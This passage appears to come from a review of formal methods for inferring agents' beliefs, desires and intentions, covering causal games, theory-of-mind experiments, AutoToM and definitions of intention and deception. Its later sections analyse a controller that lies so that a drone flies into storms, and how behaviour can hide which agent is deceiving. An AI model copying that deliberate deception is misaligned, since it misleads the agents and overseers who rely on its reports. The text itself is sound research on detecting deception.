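We can bound what the AI might believe. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was good anyway, so the data show what happens to them. For the other 60%, the AI could believe that anywhere from none to all will be healthy. It may therefore expect treatment 1 to leave between 40% and 100% of patients healthy, and treatment 0 between 20% and 80%. The difference in favour of treatment 1 is between −40 and +80 percentage points, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

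Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit all the training data but differ on the drug's effects. In one, treatment 1 would leave 80% of patients healthy and treatment 0 only 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would leave 40% healthy and treatment 0 would leave 80%. An AI would have behaved the same way throughout training with either model.

The observer can rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. For interventions that set a variable to a known value, Bellot and colleagues prove that if no decision meets this condition, the data cannot exclude any decision. The result is useful because the condition can hold. Suppose that, among patients with good blood pressure, treatment 1 still succeeds 100% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 50% of the time, but these patients now make up more than two-thirds of the training data. The worst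 case for treatment 1 then beats the best case for treatment 0, so the observer knows the AI will choose treatment 1.

Grounding in several environments can narrow the range further, much as telling Ben about café A did. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much training data there is.

The assumptions are strong, and the bounds widen as Bellot and colleagues relax them. In the medical example, the lowest possible difference in favour of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to about −0.55 (estimated by random sampling) if the AI's probabilities can be slightly wrong, by a total variation distance of up to 0.1. It falls to −0.64 if the AI pursues its own notion of health, which counts at least 90% of the healthy patients as healthy. If there is no known connection between the AI's goal and the recorded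 outcomes, it falls to −1, the lowest value possible. The observer then learns nothing from the behaviour, which is the same kind of failure that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Beliefs about counterfactuals can be even harder to recover. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour never reveals whether it thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different social group, because any behaviour is compatible both with believing that the group makes no difference and with believing that it makes a large one. They claim that behaviour does put limits on how much harm the AI thinks its decisions cause, but the formula they print seems to contain a mistake. If two treatments both always succeed, choosing one over the other harms nobody by their definition, yet the formula gives a harm of 1. Standard probability bounds do limit this kind of harm, so the general claim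 still looks right.

### What a player could see, or cared about

Psychologists have tested whether people's inferences follow Bayes' rule. Jern and Kemp, in *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams*, used a game in which a machine picks two different shapes from a set of three and puts them in Boxes 1 and 2. The player picks one of the three shapes for Box 3 and earns 10 points for each other box whose shape it doesn't match. A card may cover Box 1, or Boxes 1 and 2, while the player chooses. Participants saw the shapes from ten rounds of someone else's game and had to work out which card was used.

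In the influence diagram of the game, inferring the card means inferring which boxes have an arrow to the player's decision. If the player maximises expected points and breaks ties at random, each card predicts different results:

| Player sees | All shapes differ | Box 3 matches Box 1 | Box 3 matches Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Box 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Neither box | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

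The cards are equally probable at the start. After one round with three different shapes, the probability that the player sees both boxes is 0.55, and after ten such rounds it is over 0.99. A single match with Box 1 reduces this probability to zero.

Fifteen undergraduates rated the three cards after every round of three different records. The model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with their average ratings. A purely logical model, which only excludes cards that have become impossible, reached 0.45, because participants also learned from rounds that were improbable but not impossible under some cards. A model in which players choose options in proportion to their expected points reached 0.61, which suggests that participants expected near-perfect play. But they were less strict than the best model. When one record included a match that should have settled which card it was, some participants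 said that the player might have made a mistake.

A second experiment used the same participants and two more. Players could see every box when they chose, and the card covered some of the boxes only afterwards. Only the uncovered boxes counted towards the score. Participants now had to infer what the player cared about, and the model's correlation with their ratings was 0.92.

The model makes the same predictions in both experiments because a player who can't see Box 1 and one who doesn't care about it will both avoid matching Box 2 and otherwise choose at random. If participants hadn't known which version of the game they were watching, they couldn't have worked out from any record of play whether the player lacked knowledge or interest. An intervention could have distinguished the two, by uncovering Box 1 and checking whether the player started to avoid its shape. Jern and Kemp didn't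 need to intervene because they told participants the rules.

Jern and Kemp also tried a standard causal network that learns how the boxes depend on each other without assuming that players want points. It did fairly well in the first experiment, with a correlation of 0.86, because a choice that varies with Box 1 shows that the player can see Box 1. In the second experiment it couldn't infer anything. They point out that you can't infer a person's utilities from their actions without some assumption connecting the two, which is also the problem with the perverse Ben.

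### Joint inference about beliefs and desires

In Jern and Kemp's experiments, participants inferred either knowledge or values, with the other held fixed. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues asked people to infer beliefs and desires together.

A hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, even though that truck never appears.

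Baker and colleagues model this inference by adding perception to the café calculation. The student has an initial belief B₀, sees something P that depends on the situation S, updates his belief to B₁, and then chooses an action A that suits his desires D:

P(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The first factor uses the softmax rule, with a small penalty for every step. Without this penalty, a detour around the building would be much weaker evidence of what the student hoped to find there.

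In the first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he initially thought was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones on 73 scenarios. In one, the student always knows where the trucks are. Another omits the effort of walking, and the third omits his mental states and uses ten fitted weights to predict the ratings from his movements.

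| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse at predicting desires as well, which is good evidence that people infer beliefs and desires together. If the model assumes the student can't be wrong about the trucks, it has no good explanation for his detour and infers the wrong desire.

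The evidence against the movements-only model is weaker. It predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did, although its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed the variation within them. The correlation of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between seven types of scenario, such as "checks the far spot and comes back". Within a type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to participants' desire ratings, though somewhat related to their belief ratings.

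In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw the path of someone looking for lunch among three food carts, but not the carts themselves. They knew which food the person preferred and that the two better carts might be closed, and they had to infer where each cart was. If the person looks at the north spot, moves on to the west spot, and then returns to the north one, the most likely explanation, and the one participants favoured, is that the favourite cart is in the west but closed, the second favourite is in the north, and the worst is in the east. Over 19 paths, the full model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91, while no simpler model did better than 0.63. The movements-only model reached only 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights.

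These experiments measure how closely people's judgments match a model's, but they cannot show whether people infer beliefs accurately, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues also excluded five of the first experiment's original 78 scenarios because a rational agent would not have behaved as the student did in them, so the results reveal little about how people interpret irrational behaviour. They acknowledge that people may assume others are rational even in settings where they aren't.

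### Learning how the world works from someone's actions

An observer who doesn't know how something works can learn from the actions of an agent who does. A child who sees a parent press two buttons to turn on a television may reasonably conclude that both are necessary, since a parent who knew that one was enough would probably press only one.

In *Learning from Agentic Actions*, Teo and Ong (2021) tested this kind of inference with 171 people recruited online. Each participant watched one of three animations of a room with coloured boxes and a closed door. In the first, a person pushes a blue box and then a pink one, and the door opens nine seconds later. In the second, a robot vacuum cleaner does the same thing. In the third, the person pushes the blue box and the robot pushes the pink one. Participants rated several possible causes of the door opening from 1 to 7.

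Teo and Ong's model combines the agent's beliefs B with the true causal structure W. Given the agent's actions A, the outcome O and the desire D to open the door,

P(B, W | A, D, O) ∝ P(W) × P(B | W) × P(A | B, D) × P(O | A, W)

The factor P(B | W) contains the assumption that the agent knows how the door works. If the agent acts without purpose, the model omits beliefs and desires, and the agent's pushing both boxes no longer suggests that both were necessary.

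As the model predicts, participants gave "blue then pink" a higher rating when the person pushed both boxes than when the robot did, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). They were also more likely to name the blue box alone when the person had pushed only that box than when the person (p < 0.001) or the robot (p = 0.01) had pushed both.

The model fit other results less well. Ratings for "both boxes" hardly differed between the three animations, even though the model predicts that purposeless actions make this explanation much less likely. Participants also thought that the robot meant to open the door, rating its intention at 5.66 out of 7, compared with 6.38 for the person. Teo and Ong's original models of the robot and of the two agents together did not fit the ratings. The fits were good after they allowed the robot to be mostly intentional and the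 two agents to be cooperating, but they chose the weights for these possibilities by looking at the same ratings.

A simpler explanation, which the researchers themselves suggest, is that people may just be inclined to think that everything they saw happen was necessary. The study therefore supports the idea that intentions affect causal judgements, but it doesn't show that people make those judgements by reasoning about the agent's beliefs. A better test would use an agent that is clearly acting by accident, or one that wants to open the door but has no idea how it works. In the second case the agent still has a purpose, but its actions are no longer good evidence of how the door opens.

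### Building the model automatically

Researchers designed the models in all of these experiments by hand, deciding in advance that walking has a cost, for example, or that the student might be wrong about the trucks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate this step with a large language model. AutoToM reads a story and a question about somebody's mind, and then:

1. The language model extracts what happened from the story, and proposes a small model of the person with only the variables that seem essential.
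2. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as "she thinks the roses are fresh", and AutoToM discards the ones that look improbable.
3. It estimates each of the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, and AutoToM combines them into an answer.
4. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM tries adding another variable, such as a goal or a belief, and keeps the one that helps most.
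5. If no new variable helps enough, it includes an earlier moment from the story and tries again.

AutoToM scores each candidate model by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for every hidden variable. The score is −H − α|M|, where H is the entropy of the answer (0 for complete certainty), |M| is the number of hidden variables and α is the penalty for each one.

In one story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model includes only the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes, and it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. AutoToM then adds her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she thought were damaged, so her action is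 evidence that she believes they are fresh.

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions, with GPT-4o as its language model. They compared it with other general methods, including SimToM, which prompts a language model to take a character's perspective, and with methods built for particular kinds of question. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | AutoToM | GPT-4o alone | Best other general method | Best specialised method by others |
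|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 88.3 | 77.0 | 79.9 (SimToM) | 98.6 (SymbolicToM) |
| BigToM | 86.9 | 82.4 | 86.3 (Gemini 2.0 Pro) | – |
| MMToM-QA | 75.5 | 44.0 | 51.0 (SimToM) | 76.7 (BIP-ALM) |
| MuMA-ToM | 81.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 (GPT-4o) | 76.6 (LIMP) |
| Hi-ToM | 72.5 | 50.0 | 71.0 (SimToM) | – |
| Average | 80.9 | 63.4 | 65.8 (Gemini 2.0 Pro) | – |

The comparison with GPT-4o is the most informative, because AutoToM uses the same language model and scores 17.5 percentage points higher on average, so the explicit calculation clearly helped. The largest gain was on MMToM-QA, which has long descriptions of people searching for objects and is closest to the food-truck experiments. On BigToM and Hi-ToM, however, AutoToM was barely ahead of the best alternative. When the researchers specified the right variables for each benchmark by hand, the average rose only to 82.7, so AutoToM seems to choose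 its variables about as well as they did. All of the language models in the comparison are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of whether current ones would still benefit.

A more basic concern is that AutoToM scores models by their certainty rather than their accuracy. In the café example, the correct probability that Ben wants B after his first visit is 0.64. A bad model that puts it at 0.99 would get a better score, because its entropy is about 0.06 instead of 0.65. This probably does little harm on benchmarks, where the writers made sure each question has one right answer. It could do more harm with real people, whose behaviour often fits several explanations equally well. A good observer should then stay uncertain or find an intervention that would settle the question.

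Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to AutoToM. AutoToM gets its assumptions about how people choose from the language model, which estimates how probable each action is given a belief and a goal. These estimates may well be reasonable, since language models learn from so much writing about people, but Zhang and colleagues report that they can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

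### Looking inside a language model

When a language model answers such questions without AutoToM, its answers don't show how it reached them. It might track what each character has seen or rely on patterns in the wording. This is another identification problem, but experimenters can intervene directly on the model's internal states, which they cannot do with Ben.

A common technique, activation patching, copies internal values from one run of the model into another. For example, Sally might watch Anne move her marble from the basket to the box in one version of the story, and be out of the room during the move in another. A model that follows the story should answer that Sally will look in the box in the first version and in the basket in the second. The experimenter copies some internal values from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to "basket", those values affect what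 the model predicts about Sally.

The experimenter should also ask the model where the marble really is. If that answer changes to "basket" as well, the copied values may simply make the word "basket" more likely. If it stays "box", that is better evidence that the copied values carry information about Sally's belief in particular. Even then, the result would apply only to stories like those tested, and the model might handle a story with different wording differently.

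## What an agent would do if it knew or wanted something else

When the rescue drone lost its warning about the storm, Khan's flight rule determined what it would do instead. Knowing the rule is enough to predict what a drone would do if its rule never changes. But a drone that picks its rule to do well may pick a different one when its information, its payoff or the controller's behaviour changes. Predicting what that drone would do requires a model that includes what causes it to choose a rule.

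### Decision rules as variables

Hammond and colleagues start with a *structural causal game*, a causal game in which all randomness comes from background variables and every other variable except the decisions has a deterministic rule. Each agent then chooses a policy, which supplies the rules for its decisions. Once every agent has a policy, the game becomes an ordinary causal model and supports counterfactuals.

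A *mechanised game* adds a second variable for each variable in the game. For a chance or utility variable V, the new variable Θ_V holds the numbers that determine V's probabilities or payoffs. For a decision D, the new variable Π_D holds the agent's rule for that decision. If m_V is the value of the new variable for V, the probability of any complete outcome v is the product over all variables:

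P(v) = ∏ P(value of V | values of V's direct causes, m_V)

The new variables can also influence each other. An arrow from Θ_storm to Π_drone means the drone might choose a different rule if storms were more common, and an arrow from Π_controller to Π_drone means its choice may depend on the controller's rule. These arrows can form loops, because each agent's best rule may depend on the other's.

Each decision also has a *rationality relation*, which lists the rules the agent might choose given everything that influences the choice. If agents always choose best responses, and each agent makes only one decision, the combinations of rules that satisfy every relation are the Nash equilibria. Hammond and colleagues use a relation rather than a function because several rules may be equally good. The relation can also allow for imperfect play, for example by including any rule within some small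 margin of the best one.

### The false report

Suppose the northern route is stormy half the time. The drone gets a reward of 2 for flying north in clear weather, −4 for flying north in a storm, and 1 for flying south in any weather. The drone can't see the weather, but the controller can, and it reports either "clear" or "storm". The controller gets a reward of 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one, so it reports truthfully. The drone does best by flying north when it hears "clear" and south when it hears "storm", which gives it an average reward of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

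Now change the controller's payoff so that it receives 1 for saying "clear", whatever the weather. The effect on the drone depends on who learns of the change before choosing a policy:

| Who learns of the change | Controller's reports | Drone's route | Drone's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | honest | follows the reports | 1.5 |
| Only the controller | always "clear" | always north | −1 |
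| Both | always "clear" | always south | 1 |

If only the controller learns of the change, the drone keeps trusting the reports and flies into every storm. If the drone learns of the change too, it realises that the probability of a storm is still 0.5 after a "clear" report. Flying north would average −1, so the drone flies south.

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if it comes before the agents choose their policies, so all of them can adapt to it, and *post-policy* if it comes afterwards, so none of them can. In the mechanised game, a pre-policy intervention changes one of the added variables, and its effects travel along the arrows into the agents' decision rules. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable and does not change the decision rules. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose their policies, not on the order of moves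 in the game.

We can use the same model to work out what the drone would do if it knew about the weather, by adding an arrow from the storm to the drone's decision. If we add the arrow before the drone chooses its rule, the drone avoids every storm and averages 1.5, even with a controller that always says "clear". If we add it afterwards, nothing changes, because the drone's existing rule doesn't use the weather.

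To find out what the drone would do if it wanted something else, we change its payoff. A sturdier drone might receive 0.5 in a storm instead of −4. It still follows honest reports, since 1 is better than 0.5. But if it learns that the reports are worthless, it flies north anyway, because its average payoff there is now 1.25. The sturdier drone takes the same route whether or not it knows about the controller's new payoff.

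### Who knows about the change

The false report is neither fully pre-policy nor fully post-policy, because one agent can adapt to it and the other can't. Such mixed cases are common outside toy examples. In *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) mentions a supply chain where one firm's production breaks down and the effect on everyone else depends partly on which firms know about it.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* extends the framework to cases like these. The basic idea is to apply the changes in stages:

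1. Solve the original game, and fix the policies of the agents who will not learn of the change.
2. Apply the change.
3. Let the remaining agents choose their policies in the changed game.

Several changes, each known to different agents, require more stages, and some changes may have to be undone between stages. The work includes a proof that a suitable sequence always exists, no matter which agents can see which changes.

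Its example of a partly visible change is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. A game designer then tells only Alice that both will go free if both cooperate. Bob still defects. Alice sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and if she picks between them at random, the prisoners' combined sentence averages 4.5 years instead of 4. The result is the same whether the designer really changed the sentence or only told Alice so, because Bob defects and the two never both cooperate.

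Alice's behaviour makes sense only if she thinks Bob may also know about the new sentence. If she knew he didn't, she would expect him to defect, and she would defect too, because two years are better than five. The published algorithm, read literally, would also make her defect, since it fixes Bob's policy before she chooses hers. The framework specifies which changes each agent can see, but not what each agent thinks the others can see. Hammond and colleagues' mechanised games are similarly limited because they assume all agents know the true parameters of the game. Representing agents with inconsistent models of the game requires a different kind of model.

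An agent can sometimes gain by letting others see a change to its own policy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* analyses a game in which the first player does better with action T than with B, whatever the second player does. In equilibrium, the first player plays T and receives 2. If it publicly commits to B, the second player switches actions, and the first player receives 3. If it commits to B secretly, the second player does not switch, and the first player receives less than 2.

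### Observing, forcing and imagining a choice

Counterfactuals in games are harder to evaluate than interventions because what an agent actually did is evidence about its circumstances. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market in which half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. Getting a job raises a worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard-working worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm wants to hire hard-working people but sees only whether someone went to university.

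The game has several equilibria. In one of them, lazy workers never go to university and hard-working ones go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and 80% of the others. Three questions about going to university then have different answers:

- **A worker went to university. How well off are they, on average?** Only hard-working people go, so the answer is 5 − 1 = 4.
- **Someone forces a random worker to go, without the firm's knowledge. How well off are they?** The firm hires them, and university costs them 1.5 on average, so the answer is 3.5.
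- **A worker did not go. How well off would they have been if they had?** Only a third of the workers who stay away are hard-working, so university would have cost them 5/3 on average, and the answer is about 3.33.

Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 for the counterfactual, which seems to overlook that staying away is evidence of laziness in this equilibrium.

The effect of an intervention also depends on whether the firm knows about it. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm knows about the lottery, it learns nothing from a degree, so it hires everyone, and workers average 4.25. If it doesn't know, it keeps its old hiring rule, and workers average 3.75. Most of these answers would differ in other equilibria. For example, a worker forced to go to university could average anything from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on how the firm treats graduates. Hammond and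 colleagues therefore define the answer to a causal question as a set, with one entry for each equilibrium.

Counterfactuals are also harder to answer when agents choose randomly. Suppose a drone flies north half the time, whatever report it hears. It heard "clear" and flew north. Would it have flown north if it had heard "storm"? If it flips one coin before listening and acts on the result, it certainly would have. If it flips a new coin after each report, the probability is only 0.5. Both drones behave identically, so we can't tell from their flight records which answer is right. Hammond and colleagues assume separate coins for each rule and each situation, which is a reasonable default but still an assumption about how the drone works inside.

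An observer answering a pre-policy counterfactual must also decide how much to carry over from the actual game. Suppose the observer has worked out which of several equally good rules the controller uses, and wonders what the drone would have done with a different payoff. If the drone's payoff has no influence on the controller, it would be odd to forget the controller's rule. Hammond and colleagues describe a "closest possible world" principle, under which the observer keeps such information. For most of their analysis, however, they use a simpler principle, under which the observer works out every agent's rule afresh.

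### Interventions in a logic of knowledge

Causal games represent what agents can observe, but they have no formula for "the drone knows that there is a storm". *Thinking About Causation* (Barbero, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) adds knowledge directly to a causal model. The model contains a set of causal rules and a set of possibilities. Each possibility gives every variable a value and obeys the rules. As in Khan's logic, the agent knows whatever is true in every possibility.

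In their example, Billie is looking at a button and a sprinkler. The sprinkler runs if and only if the button is pushed and a circuit is closed. Nobody has pushed the button, the sprinkler is off, and Billie can't see the circuit. She therefore considers two possibilities. What would happen if the button were pushed? Barbero and colleagues apply the intervention to both:

| Circuit | Sprinkler now | Sprinkler after do(button = pushed) |
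|---|---|---|
| closed (the actual case) | off | on |
| open | off | off |

Pushing the button would start the sprinkler, but Billie doesn't know this, because the sprinkler wouldn't start in the second row. If she pushed the button and then saw the sprinkler running, she could rule out the open circuit. The logic has a separate operator for new information of this kind.

Applying the intervention to every possibility makes "Billie knows that the sprinkler would run if the button were pushed" equivalent to "if the button were pushed, Billie would know that the sprinkler was running", as long as Billie observes nothing new. Both statements mean that the sprinkler runs in every row of the last column. This makes sense when Billie herself is imagining the push, because someone who asks "what if I pushed the button?" knows, within the thought experiment, that the button has been pushed.

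But this treatment is wrong for a hidden change to another agent's situation. Suppose we model the false report with a variable for whether the controller is honest, and intervene to make the controller dishonest. The intervention applies to every possibility the drone considers, so the drone knows that the controller is dishonest. The model can therefore represent the drone that learns of the change and flies south, but not the one that flies into storms. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is less plausible for reasoning about other agents' knowledge, and they consider only one agent.

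If the change instead affected only the actual situation and not the drone's possibilities, the drone would have ruled out the actual situation, in which the controller is dishonest. It would then have a false belief rather than knowledge. Modeling a hidden change therefore requires a logic of belief, like the event models in which Sally thinks nothing has happened to her marble. It may also require uncertainty about the causal rules themselves, which Barbero and colleagues' model excludes because every possibility obeys the same rules.

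Barbero, Schulz and colleagues later extended this work in *Observing Interventions*, which lets the agent observe certain variables during an experiment. Billie can then learn about the circuit by pushing the button, without a separate announcement of the result. The extension is about learning from one's own experiments, so it doesn't solve the problem of changes that another agent fails to notice.

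### Knowing what would have made a difference

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) combines knowledge, time and counterfactuals in a logic for several agents. An agent knows something at a given moment if it is true in every history that looks the same to the agent up to then. The treatment of counterfactuals follows the philosopher David Lewis. "If φ had been true, ψ might have been true" holds if ψ is true in at least one of the closest histories in which φ is true. Each agent can have its own measure of closeness, so two agents can disagree about what would have happened.

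They test the logic on a simplified hiring system. In each round, a recruiter picks a preferred job field and gender, and an applicant independently picks the same two attributes. The applicant receives an offer if both match. Finkbeiner and Siber call the system explainable if, whenever applicants receive no offer, they know of some attributes that would have got them one:

K_applicant((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer) for some pair of attributes α and β.

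Here K_applicant means "the applicant knows", and ◇→ is the counterfactual.

Suppose a woman applies for an IT job when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. If she can see the recruiter's preferences afterwards, she knows that applying for the sales job would have got her an offer. If she can't, she knows only that something didn't match. The recruiter might have wanted any of five other combinations, and no single change to her application would have worked for all of them.

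The applicant in the explainable system has no more control than the one in the unexplainable system. She sees the recruiter's preferences only after applying, and the recruiter can choose new ones in the next round, so she can learn what would have changed the last outcome and still not know what to do next.

This logic handles hidden changes better than Barbero and colleagues' because it derives what an agent would know from what the agent would have observed. In a history where the controller secretly starts lying, the drone hears "clear", just as it would from an honest controller on a clear day. It considers both histories possible, so it is unsure about the weather. It neither knows that the report is false nor falsely believes it. The logic has no payoffs, so it can't be used to derive that a drone would change its policy after learning about the lie. The modeller would have to write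 that behaviour into the system.

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can always check whether a finite system satisfies a formula of their logic. This is consistent with the undecidability of epistemic planning, because they check a fully described system rather than search for a plan.

### Which systems count as agents

So far, the modeller has decided in advance which variables are decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test. It defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects.

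Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the wrong way 25% of the time. There is cheese in the right square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left one. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the mouse learns to go right. To test whether it is an agent, an experimenter:

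1. changes how the mouse's choices lead to cheese, for example by putting the cheese in the left square 90% of the time,
2. keeps the change in place over many trials, so that the mouse can learn about it, and
3. checks whether the mouse's decision rule has changed once its behaviour settles down.

The mouse starts going left, so it passes. Moving the cheese in only one trial would not be a fair test, because the mouse could not know about it. The experimenter has to make what is called a pre-policy intervention in mechanised games, which means changing the cheese's location before the mouse settles on a policy, so that the mouse can adapt to the change.

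A rock may happen to block a pipe perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues see excluding such cases as an advantage over a proposal by Orseau and colleagues, which identifies agents by how well an objective compresses a description of their behaviour. Because that proposal is based only on what a system actually does, the rock may qualify as an agent under it.

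Suppose someone rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to changes in the environment but the finished policy usually doesn't.

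This affects what it means for the drone to learn that the controller is lying. A drone with a fixed rule to fly north on hearing "clear" would do so even if told about the lie. The drone would move from the second row of the false-report table to the third only if it could plan, or if its makers learned of the lie and retrained it.

The same test can separate goals from side effects. Suppose the drone's northern route passes over a village and wakes people. To find out whether the drone is trying to wake them, we could move the village to the southern route and give the drone time to learn about the move. If it still flies north, waking people was a side effect.

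### Intention and side effects

Khan's definition made everything that happens on all of an agent's acceptable paths an intention, which included the sunrise. Ward, MacDermott, Belardinelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by the agent's reasons for choosing one policy over another. In outline, an agent intends to bring about an outcome with its policy if:

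- the policy influences whether the outcome happens,
- some alternative policy would have been at least as good for the agent if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway, and
- the outcome does not pass the second condition only because it comes bundled with something else that does the work.

The drone has no influence on the sunrise, so it does not intend it. Now suppose an honest controller says "clear" and the drone flies north. It arrives early and receives 2, whereas it would have arrived late by the southern route and received 1. If early arrival were guaranteed on either route, the drone would also receive 2 by flying south, so the southern route would be just as good. Early arrival is therefore a reason for flying north, and the drone intends it.

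If the noise over the village were guaranteed instead, flying south would still yield only 1. The drone would have the same reason as before to fly north, so it doesn't intend the noise. This holds even if the drone knows for certain that flying north will wake the village. Guaranteeing both early arrival and noise would make flying south as good as flying north, but so would guaranteeing early arrival alone, so the third condition excludes the noise.

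The definition needs the agent's utility function, so it is hard to apply to a thermostat. If we say that the thermostat wants a warm room and would rather save fuel, it passes the test for intending warmth, because leaving the heater off would be at least as good if warmth were guaranteed. But we chose that utility function ourselves. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would keep running it as the room froze, which gives us little reason to think it wants warmth. It seems best to apply Kenton and colleagues' test first and to attribute the intention to the thermostat's designers, who would have adapted to the change.

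### Belief and deception

Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define belief by comparing what an agent does with what it would do if it could observe the truth. Roughly, an agent believes a proposition φ if:

- it would act differently depending on whether it observed φ to be true or false, and
- it actually acts as it would if it observed φ to be true.

The drone that trusts the controller's false report flies north into a storm. It would fly north if it saw clear skies and south if it saw a storm. It is acting as it would if it saw clear skies, so it believes the skies are clear. This definition of belief allows the agent to be wrong, unlike the possible-situations definition of knowledge.

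A thermostat can have beliefs by this definition. If someone holds a warm hand over its sensor in a cold room, it switches the heater off, as it would if it detected a warm room. It therefore falsely believes that the room is warm. The drone has no belief about whether the villagers are asleep, since it would fly the same route either way. This is true even if it has a perfect recording of the village in its memory, because the definition covers only propositions that affect the agent's decision.

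Ward and colleagues build their definition of deception on this one. One agent deceives another about φ if:

- it intentionally causes the other agent to believe φ, or to act on that belief,
- φ is false, and
- it does not itself believe φ.

Whether the controller in the false-report example deceives the drone depends on why it says "clear". It receives a reward of 1 for saying "clear", whatever the drone does. Even if the drone were guaranteed to hold the false belief anyway, the controller would still have to say "clear" to receive the reward, so it would gain nothing by saying anything else. The controller therefore misleads the drone but does not deceive it, because the false belief is only a side effect of the report.

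Now suppose the controller is paid 1 whenever the drone flies north. In a storm, an honest report would send the drone south, and the controller would earn nothing. If the drone were guaranteed to fly north, the controller would earn just as much by reporting honestly. The controller therefore lies to influence the drone, which counts as deception. Both controllers send the same reports, and both drones fly into the same storms, so an observer who sees only the reports and the flights can't tell which controller is deceiving. Changing how the controller's pay depends on the drone's route would reveal it.

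A warning light stuck on "clear" doesn't deceive anyone, because it has no reasons for what it displays. If an engineer made it stick there to lure drones north, the engineer deceived them.

The third condition gives an odd result for a controller that always says "clear". Suppose its radar is faulty and shows clear skies during a storm. The controller would have said "clear" whatever the radar showed, so by the functional definition it has no belief about the weather, though we might call it sincerely mistaken. If it is trying to get the drone to fly north, its false report still counts as deception. This may be right, since the controller didn't care whether the report was true, but it depends on treating indifference to the truth as a lack of belief.

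### What behaviour leaves open about belief

A natural objection to these definitions is that different beliefs can produce the same behaviour. For example, the drone that knows about the controller's new payoff hears "clear", thinks there is a 50% chance of a storm, and flies south to be safe. It would also fly south if it saw a storm, and north if it saw clear skies. It therefore meets the two conditions for believing that there is a storm, even though it is only unsure.

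The mistake arises because the drone has only two options, so it has to act either like a drone that sees a storm or like one that sees clear skies. Suppose it can also check the weather before leaving, which lowers its payoff by 0.2. An unsure drone would check, because it would then average 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 instead of 1. Drones that had already seen the weather would not check. One that had seen a storm would fly south, and one that had seen clear skies would fly north. The unsure drone acts like neither, so under the definition it correctly has no belief about the storm.

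More options do not fully solve the problem. Suppose storms are bad enough that a drone flies south when it can't check the weather. The most it would give up to check is the probability of clear skies multiplied by what it gains from flying north when they are clear. A drone that thinks clear skies are 90% likely and gains 1 would give up as much as 0.9, and so would a drone that thinks they are 50% likely and gains 1.8. We can't tell the confident drone from the eager one by these choices unless we know what one of them wants. The same identification problem made it hard to tell Ben's beliefs about the cafés from his preferences.

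The usual reply is that the definitions cover only *functional* belief, meaning the role a proposition plays in an agent's decisions. They don't cover what the agent represents internally or whether it experiences anything. If two drones would act the same way under every intervention, they have the same functional beliefs, because functional belief depends on nothing else.

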